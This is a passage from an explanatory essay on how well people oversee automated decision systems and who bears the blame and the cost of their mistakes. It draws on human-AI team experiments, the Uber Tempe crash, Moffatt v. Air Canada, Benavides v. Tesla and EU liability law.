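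People working with AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two, person or machine, was better alone (g = −0.23). The result depended greatly on whether the person or the machine was better. In one set of experiments, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, but the AI alone scored 73 per cent. When the same researchers asked people to identify birds in photographs, the people alone scored 81 per cent, the AI alone 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent.

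When the AI was better than the person, adding the person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision, as at the benefits agency. Vaccaro and her co-authors suspect that people who are better than the machine at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. If so, oversight works worst where organisations have the strongest reason to automate.

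Results varied widely around these averages, and the experiments measured things like accuracy, not whether anyone could explain a decision afterwards. Still, the averages are evidence against the idea that a human check can only help.

### Overseers who receive discriminatory advice

People also expect overseers to stop a machine from discriminating. In 2023, researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether they do, with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment.

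The researchers had more than 500 members of the public add up numbers and play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. They then trained software to predict how well each person would do. The professionals saw 12 pairs of these people and chose whom to hire or lend to, earning more if their choice had performed well. Some had no AI, some had a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, and others had a "fair" AI that ignored both. The researchers told the professionals which AI they had and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

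The warning did not change how often people followed the advice, and they did not follow either AI very often. Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, participants chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Most would have earned more by always agreeing with the AI.

This weak influence still changed who got the jobs and loans. Participants somewhat favoured women without AI, showed no gender preference with the fair AI, and favoured men with the generic AI. The generic AI also made participants less likely to choose Italians.

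Gaudeul and her co-authors conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. This is awkward for lawmakers who worry mainly about blind trust, because the professionals passed on the machine's discrimination even though they distrusted it. In later interviews with 13 participants, interviewees said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends relying less on individual overseers and more on a system that monitors outcomes and gives decision-makers data about their own biases.

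In an American experiment, people agreed with the machine much more closely. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 people recruited online. Participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three candidates for interview. Two candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and these four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unsuitable, so a participant who rejected that candidate had to pick two people from one group and one from the other.

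Without AI, or with balanced recommendations, participants showed no significant racial preference. When a simulated AI recommended only the white candidates for a high-status job, participants favoured them 90 per cent of the time, and when it recommended only the non-white candidates, the figure was about 91 per cent. Wilson and her co-authors also tested a milder bias, modelled on that of real language models, and participants' choices matched it closely. Even some people who rated the advice as poor were influenced by it.

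Some participants took a test of unconscious racial associations before they chose. Their choices seemed to fit racial stereotypes about 13 per cent less, but none of the specific comparisons was statistically significant. On this evidence, employers should not expect much from a short bias test.

The candidates were about equally good, so these participants were not careless to break ties by following the AI, and no single choice was a mistake. The discrimination existed only in the pattern across many decisions, which someone who looks at one file at a time cannot see. The same is true of the benefits software's treatment of people who change jobs. A caseworker might see a handful of these claimants in a day and find nothing odd about any of them. Only someone who compares the results for thousands of claimants could notice the problem, and nobody at the agency has that job.

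### Reviewing what language models produce

Most of the experiments before 2024 used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find new studies and extract the numbers. Their October 2026 run covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

Again, people working with AI do better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever does better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). The negative figure comes from only 171 results, because most of the original researchers never tested the AI alone. The AI agents may also have misread some papers, and the researchers using them checked only 30 papers by hand at each step. But such errors would be unlikely to reproduce the earlier result.

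In the 2024 analysis, explanations from the AI made no significant difference, but in the new one, people improved more when they received explanations. Performance was also better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat both findings as exploratory because the experiments differ in many other ways.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) looked more directly at whether people catch a language model's mistakes. More than 420 people answered questions that tested their knowledge, understanding of long texts and ability to detect deception. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered the same questions. The model was right 68.9 per cent of the time, while the people's majority answer was right 49.9 per cent of the time.

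People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 per cent of the questions, so a perfect method of choosing between their answers could have added only about nine points to the model's score. The best method tested added 0.4 points. It sent a question to people when the model seemed unsure, but the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

The researchers then took the 191 questions on which the model was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, slightly above the model's 37.7. They improved by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the model got right but by only 5.3 points on the ones it got wrong, a change that was not statistically significant. The help mostly led people to agree with the model when it was right, which is of little use to an overseer.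 Much stronger models are now available, and their mistakes are probably fewer and harder to spot.

Language models also produce text that looks reliable. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites studies in which users took fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy, and experienced programmers assumed code was correct because it had passed its tests. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes an experiment by Wang and Wang in which people gave feedback to an AI coding agent after seeing only the visible results of its work. They could not locate the underlying faults, and the agent never completed a full task successfully.

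A better display may not be enough for people to oversee AI agents well. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) examined how people check agents' work in three user studies. Participants missed small errors that had large effects. A new interface, which listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. An agency that asked its caseworkers whether they felt in control of the software would therefore learn very little about how many of its mistakes they catch.

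### Why reviewers miss mistakes

A caseworker may confirm a wrong flag because she trusts the software too much, lacks the skill or time to check the flag, or has stopped expecting mistakes, and each cause needs a different remedy.

Automation bias can lead people to act on bad advice, as when a caseworker confirms a flag even though a payslip contradicts it. It can also lead them to do nothing because the system hasn't alerted them, as when the caseworker ignores an obvious overpayment in an unflagged file.

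In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) explain why this bias persists. People who work with a reliable system have good reason to turn their attention to other tasks. If nothing bad happens for a while, they may develop what psychologists call "learned carelessness". Training helps somewhat, but Green reports that it does not remove the bias.

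A more promising remedy is to have people form their own view before they see the software's output. This would be hard at the agency, because caseworkers receive only files the software has flagged, so they know its result before they start reading. The agency could mix in some unflagged files, though this would add to the caseworkers' workload.

Loss of skill takes longer. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out the irony that an organisation brings in a machine because it outperforms people, then asks the same people to check it. Meanwhile, they get less practice at the work. A caseworker who joined the agency after it bought the software might never have investigated a claim from the beginning, and would have trouble recognising a mistaken flag even with an afternoon to study it. Experiments that last an hour cannot detect this loss, and Vaccaro and colleagues say their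 results do not establish what happens to people's skills over time. Regular practice without the software seems the obvious remedy.

Time pressure can prevent people from checking automated decisions properly even when they have no automation bias. The agency's caseworkers know that one flag in ten is wrong. They may distrust every score and still not have time to call the claimant's employer. Warning them about automation bias won't help. How much time matters in general is less clear. Everyone in the résumé experiment had four minutes, so we can't tell whether ten would have made participants more independent.

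Finally, people tend to miss things that are rare. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) calls this the low-prevalence effect of human search, which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues described in 2005. It happens even when no machine is involved, as when someone who has searched hundreds of suitcases and found no weapon becomes more likely to miss the next weapon. Mistakes are fairly common at the agency now. If the vendor improved the software until only one flag in 100 was wrong, each caseworker would have about one wrong flag to find in her hundred files, and would probably be worse at finding it than she is now.

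A reviewer may also be wrong about how often the machine errs. *Counting the Bandages* tested this with an AI model as the reviewer, so the result is only suggestive for people. The draft contained a wrong figure in 30 per cent of cases. The reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews when it worked from a rate of 3 per cent, but always looked something up when it worked from the true rate. A vendor that exaggerates its product's accuracy may therefore also weaken the customer's oversight.

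### When a review adds mistakes

A reviewer must catch the system's wrong flags and also leave the correct ones in place.

Of the agency's 1,000 daily flags, 900 are right and 100 are wrong. If caseworkers confirm everything, 100 people wrongly lose their benefits. Suppose instead that the caseworkers try hard in the few minutes they have. They catch 30 of the 100 wrong flags, but they also clear 5 per cent of the 900 right ones by mistake. That leaves 70 wrongful suspensions and lets 45 overpayments continue. Errors rise from 100 to 115, even though the caseworkers are six times as likely to clear a wrong flag as a right one.

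Let *c* be the share of wrong flags that caseworkers catch, and *f* the share of right flags that they clear by mistake. Review removes 100*c* errors and adds 900*f*, so it reduces the total only if

100*c* > 900*f*, or *c* > 9*f*.

The catch rate must be more than nine times the false-clearance rate. If the false-clearance rate is 5 per cent, the caseworkers would have to catch more than 45 of the 100 wrong flags. If they can catch only 30, they must clear less than about 3.3 per cent of the correct flags.

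The nine is the ratio of right flags to wrong ones. If a share *p* of the flags is wrong, the catch rate *c* must exceed *f*(1 − *p*)/*p*, where *f* is the false-clearance rate. With one wrong flag in 100, the catch rate must be more than 99 times the false-clearance rate. A caseworker who caught every wrong flag but mistakenly cleared just over 1 per cent of the right ones would therefore make more errors than she corrected. More accurate software makes it harder for a review to reduce errors, even if people notice rare errors as easily as common ones.

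However, this calculation treats all errors as equal, although a wrongful suspension does more harm than a missed overpayment, which the agency may recover later. If a wrongful suspension counts three times as much, confirming every flag does 300 points of harm and the hurried review does 3 × 70 + 45 = 255. The condition loosens to *c* > 3*f*, which the caseworkers meet easily. Their review is worthwhile whenever a wrongful suspension counts more than one and a half times as much as a missed overpayment.

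The agency could also have its ten caseworkers spend the full 20 minutes on each of 240 randomly chosen flags and confirm the other 760 without reading them. About 24 of the 240 flags would be wrong. The table assumes that a full check always gives the right answer.

| What caseworkers do | Wrongful suspensions | Missed overpayments | Total errors | Total if a wrongful suspension counts three times |
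|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm every flag | 100 | 0 | 100 | 300 |
| Reject 5 per cent of flags at random | 95 | 45 | 140 | 330 |
| Review every flag quickly | 70 | 45 | 115 | 255 |
| Check 240 flags fully, confirm the rest | 76 | 0 | 76 | 228 |

By either count, checking a quarter of the flags properly is better than glancing at all of them. It may still be unacceptable, because whether a claimant got a real check would depend on luck. Nine out of ten unchecked flags are right, so anyone who thinks a wrongful suspension is more than nine times as bad as a missed overpayment should not suspend people because of them.

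The calculation also shows that a review's rejection rate can be misleading. The hurried caseworkers reject 75 flags a day, 45 of them wrongly. If they rejected only five, all correctly, the agency would make 95 errors a day instead of 115. Green notes that some official guidance treats a process as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. A court that had only the rejection rate might therefore think better of the hurried caseworkers than of those who rejected five flags, although the hurried ones make more errors.

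### Where people and machines do better together

The best-known success is in breast cancer screening. In Sweden's MASAI trial, which involved more than 100,000 women, two radiologists read each mammogram in the control group. In the other group, AI software first rated the risk of cancer, then one radiologist read most of the images and two read those with the highest risk. Radiologists in the AI group detected 29 per cent more cancers, with about the same rate of false alarms and 44 per cent fewer readings.

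The trial shows that software can help direct people's attention to where it is most useful. It does not show that radiologists correct the software's mistakes, because nobody tested the software alone. Instead of directing attention this way, the benefits agency gives every flag the same 4.8 minutes. It could at least try giving more time to the files where a mistake would do most harm, such as those of claimants with children or rent arrears.

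Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied a decision much closer to the agency's. Teams of child protection workers in an American county must decide within minutes which families to investigate after reports of possible abuse. In a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681, some cases came with a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the risk of a child going into foster care. The teams were free to ignore the score, but they consulted it in at least 73 per cent of decisions.

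Access to the score reduced children's hospital admissions for injuries by 21 per cent, although the teams did not investigate more often overall or simply choose the children with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that the score, which summarised a family's history, left them more time to think about the new allegation. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score also did better than the algorithm would have done alone, but this is less certain than the other findings because a trial without human decisions was legally and practically impossible.

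These workers also had only minutes, so lack of time cannot fully explain poor oversight. But they had advantages that the agency's caseworkers lack. They knew what the caller had just reported, which was not an input to the algorithm. They discussed each case in a team of about five. And the score was one piece of information in a decision they were making anyway, rather than a verdict to confirm.

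The bird experiment fits this explanation, since the people in it also had knowledge the machine lacked. An AI system can also add to what people know. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) mentions a randomised trial in which chatbots helped benefits caseworkers answer factual questions, as long as the chatbots were accurate.

The agency's caseworkers mostly look at the same records as the software, so they have little to add. Phoning the claimant could give them new information but takes too long. A text message asking whether she had recently changed jobs would be much quicker, and might have prevented her suspension.

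### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues try to say in general terms what an overseer needs. They assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and they argue that a person can do this only if four conditions hold:

- Causal power: she can change what the system does or what follows from it.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation, the risk and the ways to reduce it.
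- Self-control: she can decide what to do, carry it out and keep her attention on the task.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for other people's interests.

The caseworkers have causal power, because rejecting a flag keeps the payments going. They have poor epistemic access, because nobody told them how the software treats job changes and they have no time to find out. Their self-control probably weakens after the eightieth file of the day. They may start the day with good intentions but lose them if their manager praises only the people who clear their queue.

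Paperwork can also affect intentions. Sterz and her co-authors point out that people may avoid overriding a system if they then have to file a report. If the agency demanded a written justification for every rejected flag but none for a confirmed one, caseworkers would save time by agreeing with the software. It should ask for the same explanation either way. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that overseers are more likely to have the right intentions if their work is satisfying and they feel that it matters.

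Sterz and her co-authors argue that someone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for reducing the risk. An effective overseer is therefore a morally responsible person who also has fitting intentions. So if the agency admits that its caseworkers could not have known the flag was wrong, it cannot also hold them responsible for confirming it.

This goes slightly too far, because ignorance would not excuse a caseworker who skipped the training on purpose. But the agency's caseworkers did not choose their workload.

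The four conditions are better for finding problems than for deciding whether oversight is good enough. Sterz and her co-authors leave open how much knowledge or power is sufficient, because it depends on the setting. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. The agency needs both approaches, because counting errors would show that the quick review is poor and the four conditions would help the agency work out why.

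### Testing oversight before relying on it

Green thinks governments should stop assuming that oversight works and make agencies prove it. An agency that wants to use an algorithm for important decisions would first have to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable. Green would also ban some uses, such as facial recognition by the police.

For other uses, the answer depends on how trustworthy the algorithm is and how much human discretion the decision needs. If the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision follows clear rules, a machine can make it largely alone. For example, a pension office can automatically stop payments when the registry records a death. If the algorithm is untrustworthy and the decision requires judgement, people should decide without it. In cases between these two, the agency should keep human decisions by default and add the algorithm only if research shows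 that it improves them.

Benefit entitlement follows fairly clear rules, but software that is wrong one time in ten is hardly reliable enough to stop someone's income. The agency would therefore have to show that its caseworkers make better decisions with the software than without it, and that they can do the checking the agency expects of them. Green suggests running experiments first with ordinary people, which is quick and cheap, and then with the officials who would do the work. None of the 41 policies required such a test. Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective oversight, but it does not require an experiment to show that people can provide it.

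The agency could test the caseworkers' review at little cost. Its ten caseworkers could review 1,000 old flags in a day at their normal speed, and other staff could then spend 20 minutes checking each one. The test would take about 52 working days of staff time, or little more than a day for each of the 42 people the agency would need to check all its flags properly. If the caseworkers caught 30 of the 100 wrong flags, the agency could be fairly confident that their true catch rate was between about 20 and 40 per cent. It would then know, before suspending anyone, that the check the director was relying on did not work.

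A fair test would also include the agency's old procedure, because caseworkers made mistakes before there was any software. If they used to suspend 200 people wrongly each day, a process with 115 errors would be a great improvement. Critics could say that Green's proposal puts the burden of proof on the new system and lets a worse old one continue in the meantime. Green's requirement that the algorithm improve human decisions partly answers this, because showing an improvement requires measuring what people did before.

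A harder problem is that caseworkers will probably concentrate more in a test, when they know someone is marking their answers, than they do on an ordinary day. Green therefore wants agencies to keep monitoring oversight after they adopt an algorithm. An agency could mix old files with known answers into the daily queue without telling caseworkers which ones they were. Ten such files a day would take up about a tenth of each caseworker's time. If most of them were files the algorithm had flagged wrongly, caseworkers would also see wrong flags more often, which might keep them alert.

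In the second stage of Green's proposal, the agency publishes its justification, and the public or an elected body must approve it before the agency can use the algorithm. The director would have to tell a parliamentary committee that her staff catch 30 per cent of wrongful suspensions, and ask it to accept that they miss the other 70 per cent. The committee might agree, but it could not say later that it had relied on the caseworkers to catch every wrongful suspension.

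## Who is blamed and who pays

When an automated system makes a mistake, the easiest person to blame is whoever had the job of catching it, such as the caseworker who confirmed the system's flag on the claimant.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how people take the blame for automated systems they barely controlled. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator. According to EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers who work in industry, this may happen by accident or on purpose. Elish's cases include Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the aircraft.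 Public discussion focused on the pilots' errors.

Elish's term applies only when the operator gets more blame than they deserve, because an operator who had real control and misused it is at fault. The two cases can be hard to tell apart, as a death in Arizona shows.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over if the system failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

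| Seconds before impact | The driving system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle | Had just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "unknown object" and "vehicle" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classified her as an unknown object partly in its lane and planned to steer around her | Looking down |
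| 1.2 | Recognised an imminent collision and held back from braking for one second | Looked up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengaged when Vasquez took over | Turned the steering wheel |

The software discarded its record of Herzberg's movements every time it changed her classification, so it could not predict her path. Uber had not designed it to expect people to cross the road away from a crosswalk, although its test drivers had sometimes seen them do so. Uber had deliberately added the one-second delay to avoid violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms. It relied on the test driver to deal with real emergencies, but the system did not warn the driver when the delay began.

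Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. Her lawyers said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at work messages on another phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). She wasn't watching the road on either account, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

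Uber had switched off the Volvo's emergency braking during tests, partly because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the operators in each car from two to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and the unit that ran the tests had no safety division.

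The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to address their complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

Prosecutors declined to charge Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. Uber had settled privately with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash.

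Vasquez is only partly a moral crumple zone. Unlike the caseworker, she could probably have prevented the harm by following her employer's instructions. But the NTSB also describes her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, and says that people are very poor at watching for a machine's failures. Uber relied on one person as the final safeguard and did little to keep her attention on the road. She and the people who made those decisions all deserved some blame, but only she faced criminal charges.

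### Experiments on blame

The driver in Tempe had a television show on her phone, which made her unusually easy to blame, so that crash alone can't show how people normally divide blame. Awad et al. (2020) asked Americans about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. In each of the main cases, one driver was in charge and another monitored the first, and either could be a person or a machine.

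When only one driver made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that driver, human or not. When both did, as in Tempe, they blamed the human more. In the first study, with 786 participants, the difference was about 17 points on a 100-point scale. Participants also blamed a machine in charge of the car less when a person was monitoring it (57) than when another machine was (68), although it had made the same mistake.

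The effect was about 11 points when participants read realistic newspaper articles, but under 3 points in a representative sample of 2,000 Americans. Awad and colleagues worried that juries would be too lenient with car makers and suggested that safety standards should come from national regulation. The smallest effect makes this worry less pressing, though it is in the same direction.

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, tested whether people excuse a driver who could hardly have prevented the crash. Each of 250 participants read about a car that suddenly asked its driver to take over. The driver had been paying attention, using the entertainment system or daydreaming. Participants recognised that distracted drivers were less able to take over, but blamed them about 10 points more than attentive ones. Whether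 the distraction was deliberate made no significant difference. Participants blamed the car and its maker roughly 55 to 65 points less than the driver, and did not blame them more when the driver was less able to act.

People who choose to read the news while supervising a car can fairly expect some blame. The result for daydreamers is more troubling, because minds wander during monotonous tasks whether or not people want them to.

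Researchers have found similar results outside driving. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 participants. Participants read about a two-member team that processed bank loans and made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. Nothing in the story showed which member was at fault. Participants held the human 7 to 14 points more responsible when the other member was an AI system than when it was a person, even when they imagined themselves in the human's place. They seemed to do so because they thought the AI had less autonomy.

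Limiting an overseer's options does not seem to shift responsibility to the developer either. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a support system left overseers with six, four, two or one possible interventions, and their ratings of the AI's and the developer's responsibility did not change with the number. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reversed the usual roles by having an AI system instruct a person, who then hacked bank accounts. The results fit earlier findings that people blame a system less than a human for the same decision.

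Participants in these experiments didn't have to decide what anyone should pay. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues came closer in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026). They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and divide fault among the victim, the company that deployed an AI system, the person who used it and the system itself. About 36 per cent blamed the system in at least one case. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again.

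One juror put 10 per cent of the fault on the victim, 40 on the deployer, 35 on the user and 15 on the AI. When the AI was no longer an option, the juror lowered the deployer's share to 30 per cent and raised the victim's to 25 and the user's to 45. In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, the victim or the user ended up with a larger share. In 26, the increase was larger than if everyone's original share had been scaled up equally.

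This matters because most American states reduce damages by the victim's share of the fault. On a loss of $100,000, the victim in this example would get $75,000 instead of $90,000. In the few places that deny compensation to anyone who was even slightly at fault, the victim would get nothing either way.

### How the law assigns a loss

Like the law, the public seems to separate who should pay from who deserves blame. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm by machines but expected developers to pay more.

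Negligence still requires fault, but a court judges fault by what a reasonable person would have done, even if the defendant meant well. The agency's director might be negligent because a reasonable director would have calculated that reviewing 1,000 flags at 20 minutes each would take more time than the agency had allowed. The caseworker might not be negligent, because nobody could have reviewed a flag much better in 4.8 minutes.

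The claimant would still have trouble suing for negligence. She would have to prove what went wrong inside an organisation, and perhaps software, that she cannot inspect. Common-law courts are also often reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss, or against a public body for the way it runs a benefits scheme. An ordinary appeal would probably be a better way to recover her payments, though it might not cover her late fees.

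Negligence law can also discourage overseers from disagreeing with a machine. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* used the story of a cancer patient harmed by chemotherapy after her doctor had accepted or rejected an AI system's advice, and concluded that following the advice can reduce the doctor's liability. A doctor who knows this has a reason to accept advice she doubts.

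In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger won a negligence claim at Canada's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It suggested that he could apply after his trip, but the airline's staff later told him that he could not. Air Canada denied liability, arguing in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this argument "remarkable" and rejected it, as Khan (2024) reports in *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability*.

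The tribunal held that the airline owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded him $650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). Nobody had to identify the employee who made the mistake or explain why the chatbot gave that answer.

This small-claims decision does not bind other courts. The law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* also points out that the chatbot may not have used AI at all. This matters little, since the tribunal thought it made no difference whether the wrong information came from a chatbot or an ordinary web page. By the same reasoning, the benefits agency could not avoid responsibility by treating its software as a separate party.

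Vicarious liability is the rule that makes a delivery company pay for its driver's carelessness. It requires an employee to have committed a legal wrong, which software cannot do. If an agency replaced a careless caseworker with software that made the same mistakes, a claimant could lose one way to get compensation.

Nguyen and colleagues discuss closing this loophole by treating an AI system like its deployer's employee, so that the deployer would bear the system's whole share of the fault. Companies could then no longer use a machine's autonomy as an excuse, and would have one less reason to replace staff with machines. A court would still need to decide when a machine's mistake counts as careless. It could ask whether a competent employee would have made the same mistake, but that test would be too lenient for tasks that machines do much better than people.

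Strict product liability makes the manufacturer of a defective product pay for the harm it causes, even if the manufacturer was careful. The American judge Roger Traynor argued for this in 1944 on the grounds that a manufacturer can insure itself against injuries and spread the cost among its customers, while an injured person might have to bear a ruinous loss alone. The victim need not prove carelessness but must usually prove that the product was defective. Proving this is not straightforward when everyone expects the software to make some mistakes, because the acceptable error rate depends on what the software is used for. An error rate of one in ten may be fine for suggesting which files to read first but unacceptable for stopping people's income.

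The rules for dividing damages between defendants also affect how much a victim recovers. Suppose the claimant won her €300 in late fees, and a court put 60 per cent of the fault on the agency and 40 per cent on the vendor. Under proportionate liability, the agency would owe €180 and the vendor €120, and she would lose the €120 if the vendor had gone bankrupt. Joint and several liability removes much of the problem of many hands for the victim, because she could collect the full €300 from the agency, which would then have to recover the vendor's share.

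### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV that Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside. She died and he was severely injured.

In August 2025, a Miami jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, which together made up Tesla's share of a total loss of about $129 million. McGee, who had settled with them separately, was responsible for the rest. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to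 punish a defendant and deter others.

Like the participants in Awad's experiments, the jury blamed the driver more than the car's maker. But the punitive damages do not suggest that jurors are lenient with manufacturers. Jurors hear far more about a company's conduct than people who read a short story online, and Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which jurors held companies to a higher standard than individuals. One verdict is not enough to show which tendency is stronger.

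The award may also shrink. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict because the evidence "more than supports" it, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Tesla appealed, and the case was still pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to reverse the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensation, the limit would be about $128 million.

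The Chamber, which represents American businesses, objects that the verdict would create a duty to install safety features that are not standard in the industry. The objection has some merit, because after a crash it is easy to think of a feature that would have prevented it. But if following the industry's usual practice were always enough, car makers could reduce their legal duties by all keeping their safety standards low.

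### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive it replaces still governs older products. Nguyen and colleagues contrast the EU's approach with the United States, where no state has enacted a strict liability rule for AI products.

The new directive explicitly treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. It exempts free and open-source software unless someone supplies it as part of a business. A company that builds someone else's model into its own product counts as a manufacturer, and the model's supplier can also be liable if the model was defective. Victims can claim the full amount from any liable company.

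Suppose the robot in Porter's care home, which injured a resident while helping him stand up, had gone on sale in 2027. The resident would have to show that it was defective, meaning less safe than people were entitled to expect or than the law required, and that the defect caused his injuries. Once his evidence made the claim plausible, a court could order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results, while protecting its trade secrets.

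The court would presume a defect in three situations:

- the manufacturer failed to disclose the evidence
- the robot broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of injury
- it obviously malfunctioned during normal use.

If the robot's complexity still made the case excessively difficult to prove, the resident would only have to show that a defect, or its link to his injury, was likely. The manufacturer could try to rebut any of these presumptions.

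The manufacturer could not escape liability just by showing that the robot had learned the dangerous movement after the sale. When the court decides how safe people could expect a product to be, it must consider the product's ability to keep learning. So a manufacturer can owe damages even without the kind of control that Matthias thought makers had lost. But manufacturers have a defence if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, unless a country has chosen to exclude it. The resident might therefore get no compensation when the robot's behaviour was most surprising.

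The directive would not help the claimant with her late fees. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial losses or discrimination, which are the harms people mostly suffer when software makes wrong decisions about benefits, loans or jobs.

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 that could have covered some of these losses. It would have kept national rules based on fault but made it easier to connect the fault with the harm. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and could have presumed, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had led to a system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement.

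Even this directive might not have helped the claimant, because the Commission did not intend it to cover harm from a human decision that merely took an AI system's advice into account. The agency could again have said that its caseworker made the decision. Her best claim under EU law is probably the GDPR's right to compensation for harm from a breach of its rules. If a court decided that the flags were the real decisions and that no law authorised them, she could ask the agency for the €300.

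### Laws against blaming the machine or its user

California has banned the kind of argument that Air Canada made. Under AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously. The law creates no new liability. Defendants can still dispute what caused the harm, argue that it was unforeseeable or blame another person or company. A developer can therefore still make much of Matthias's argument by basing it on foreseeability instead of autonomy.

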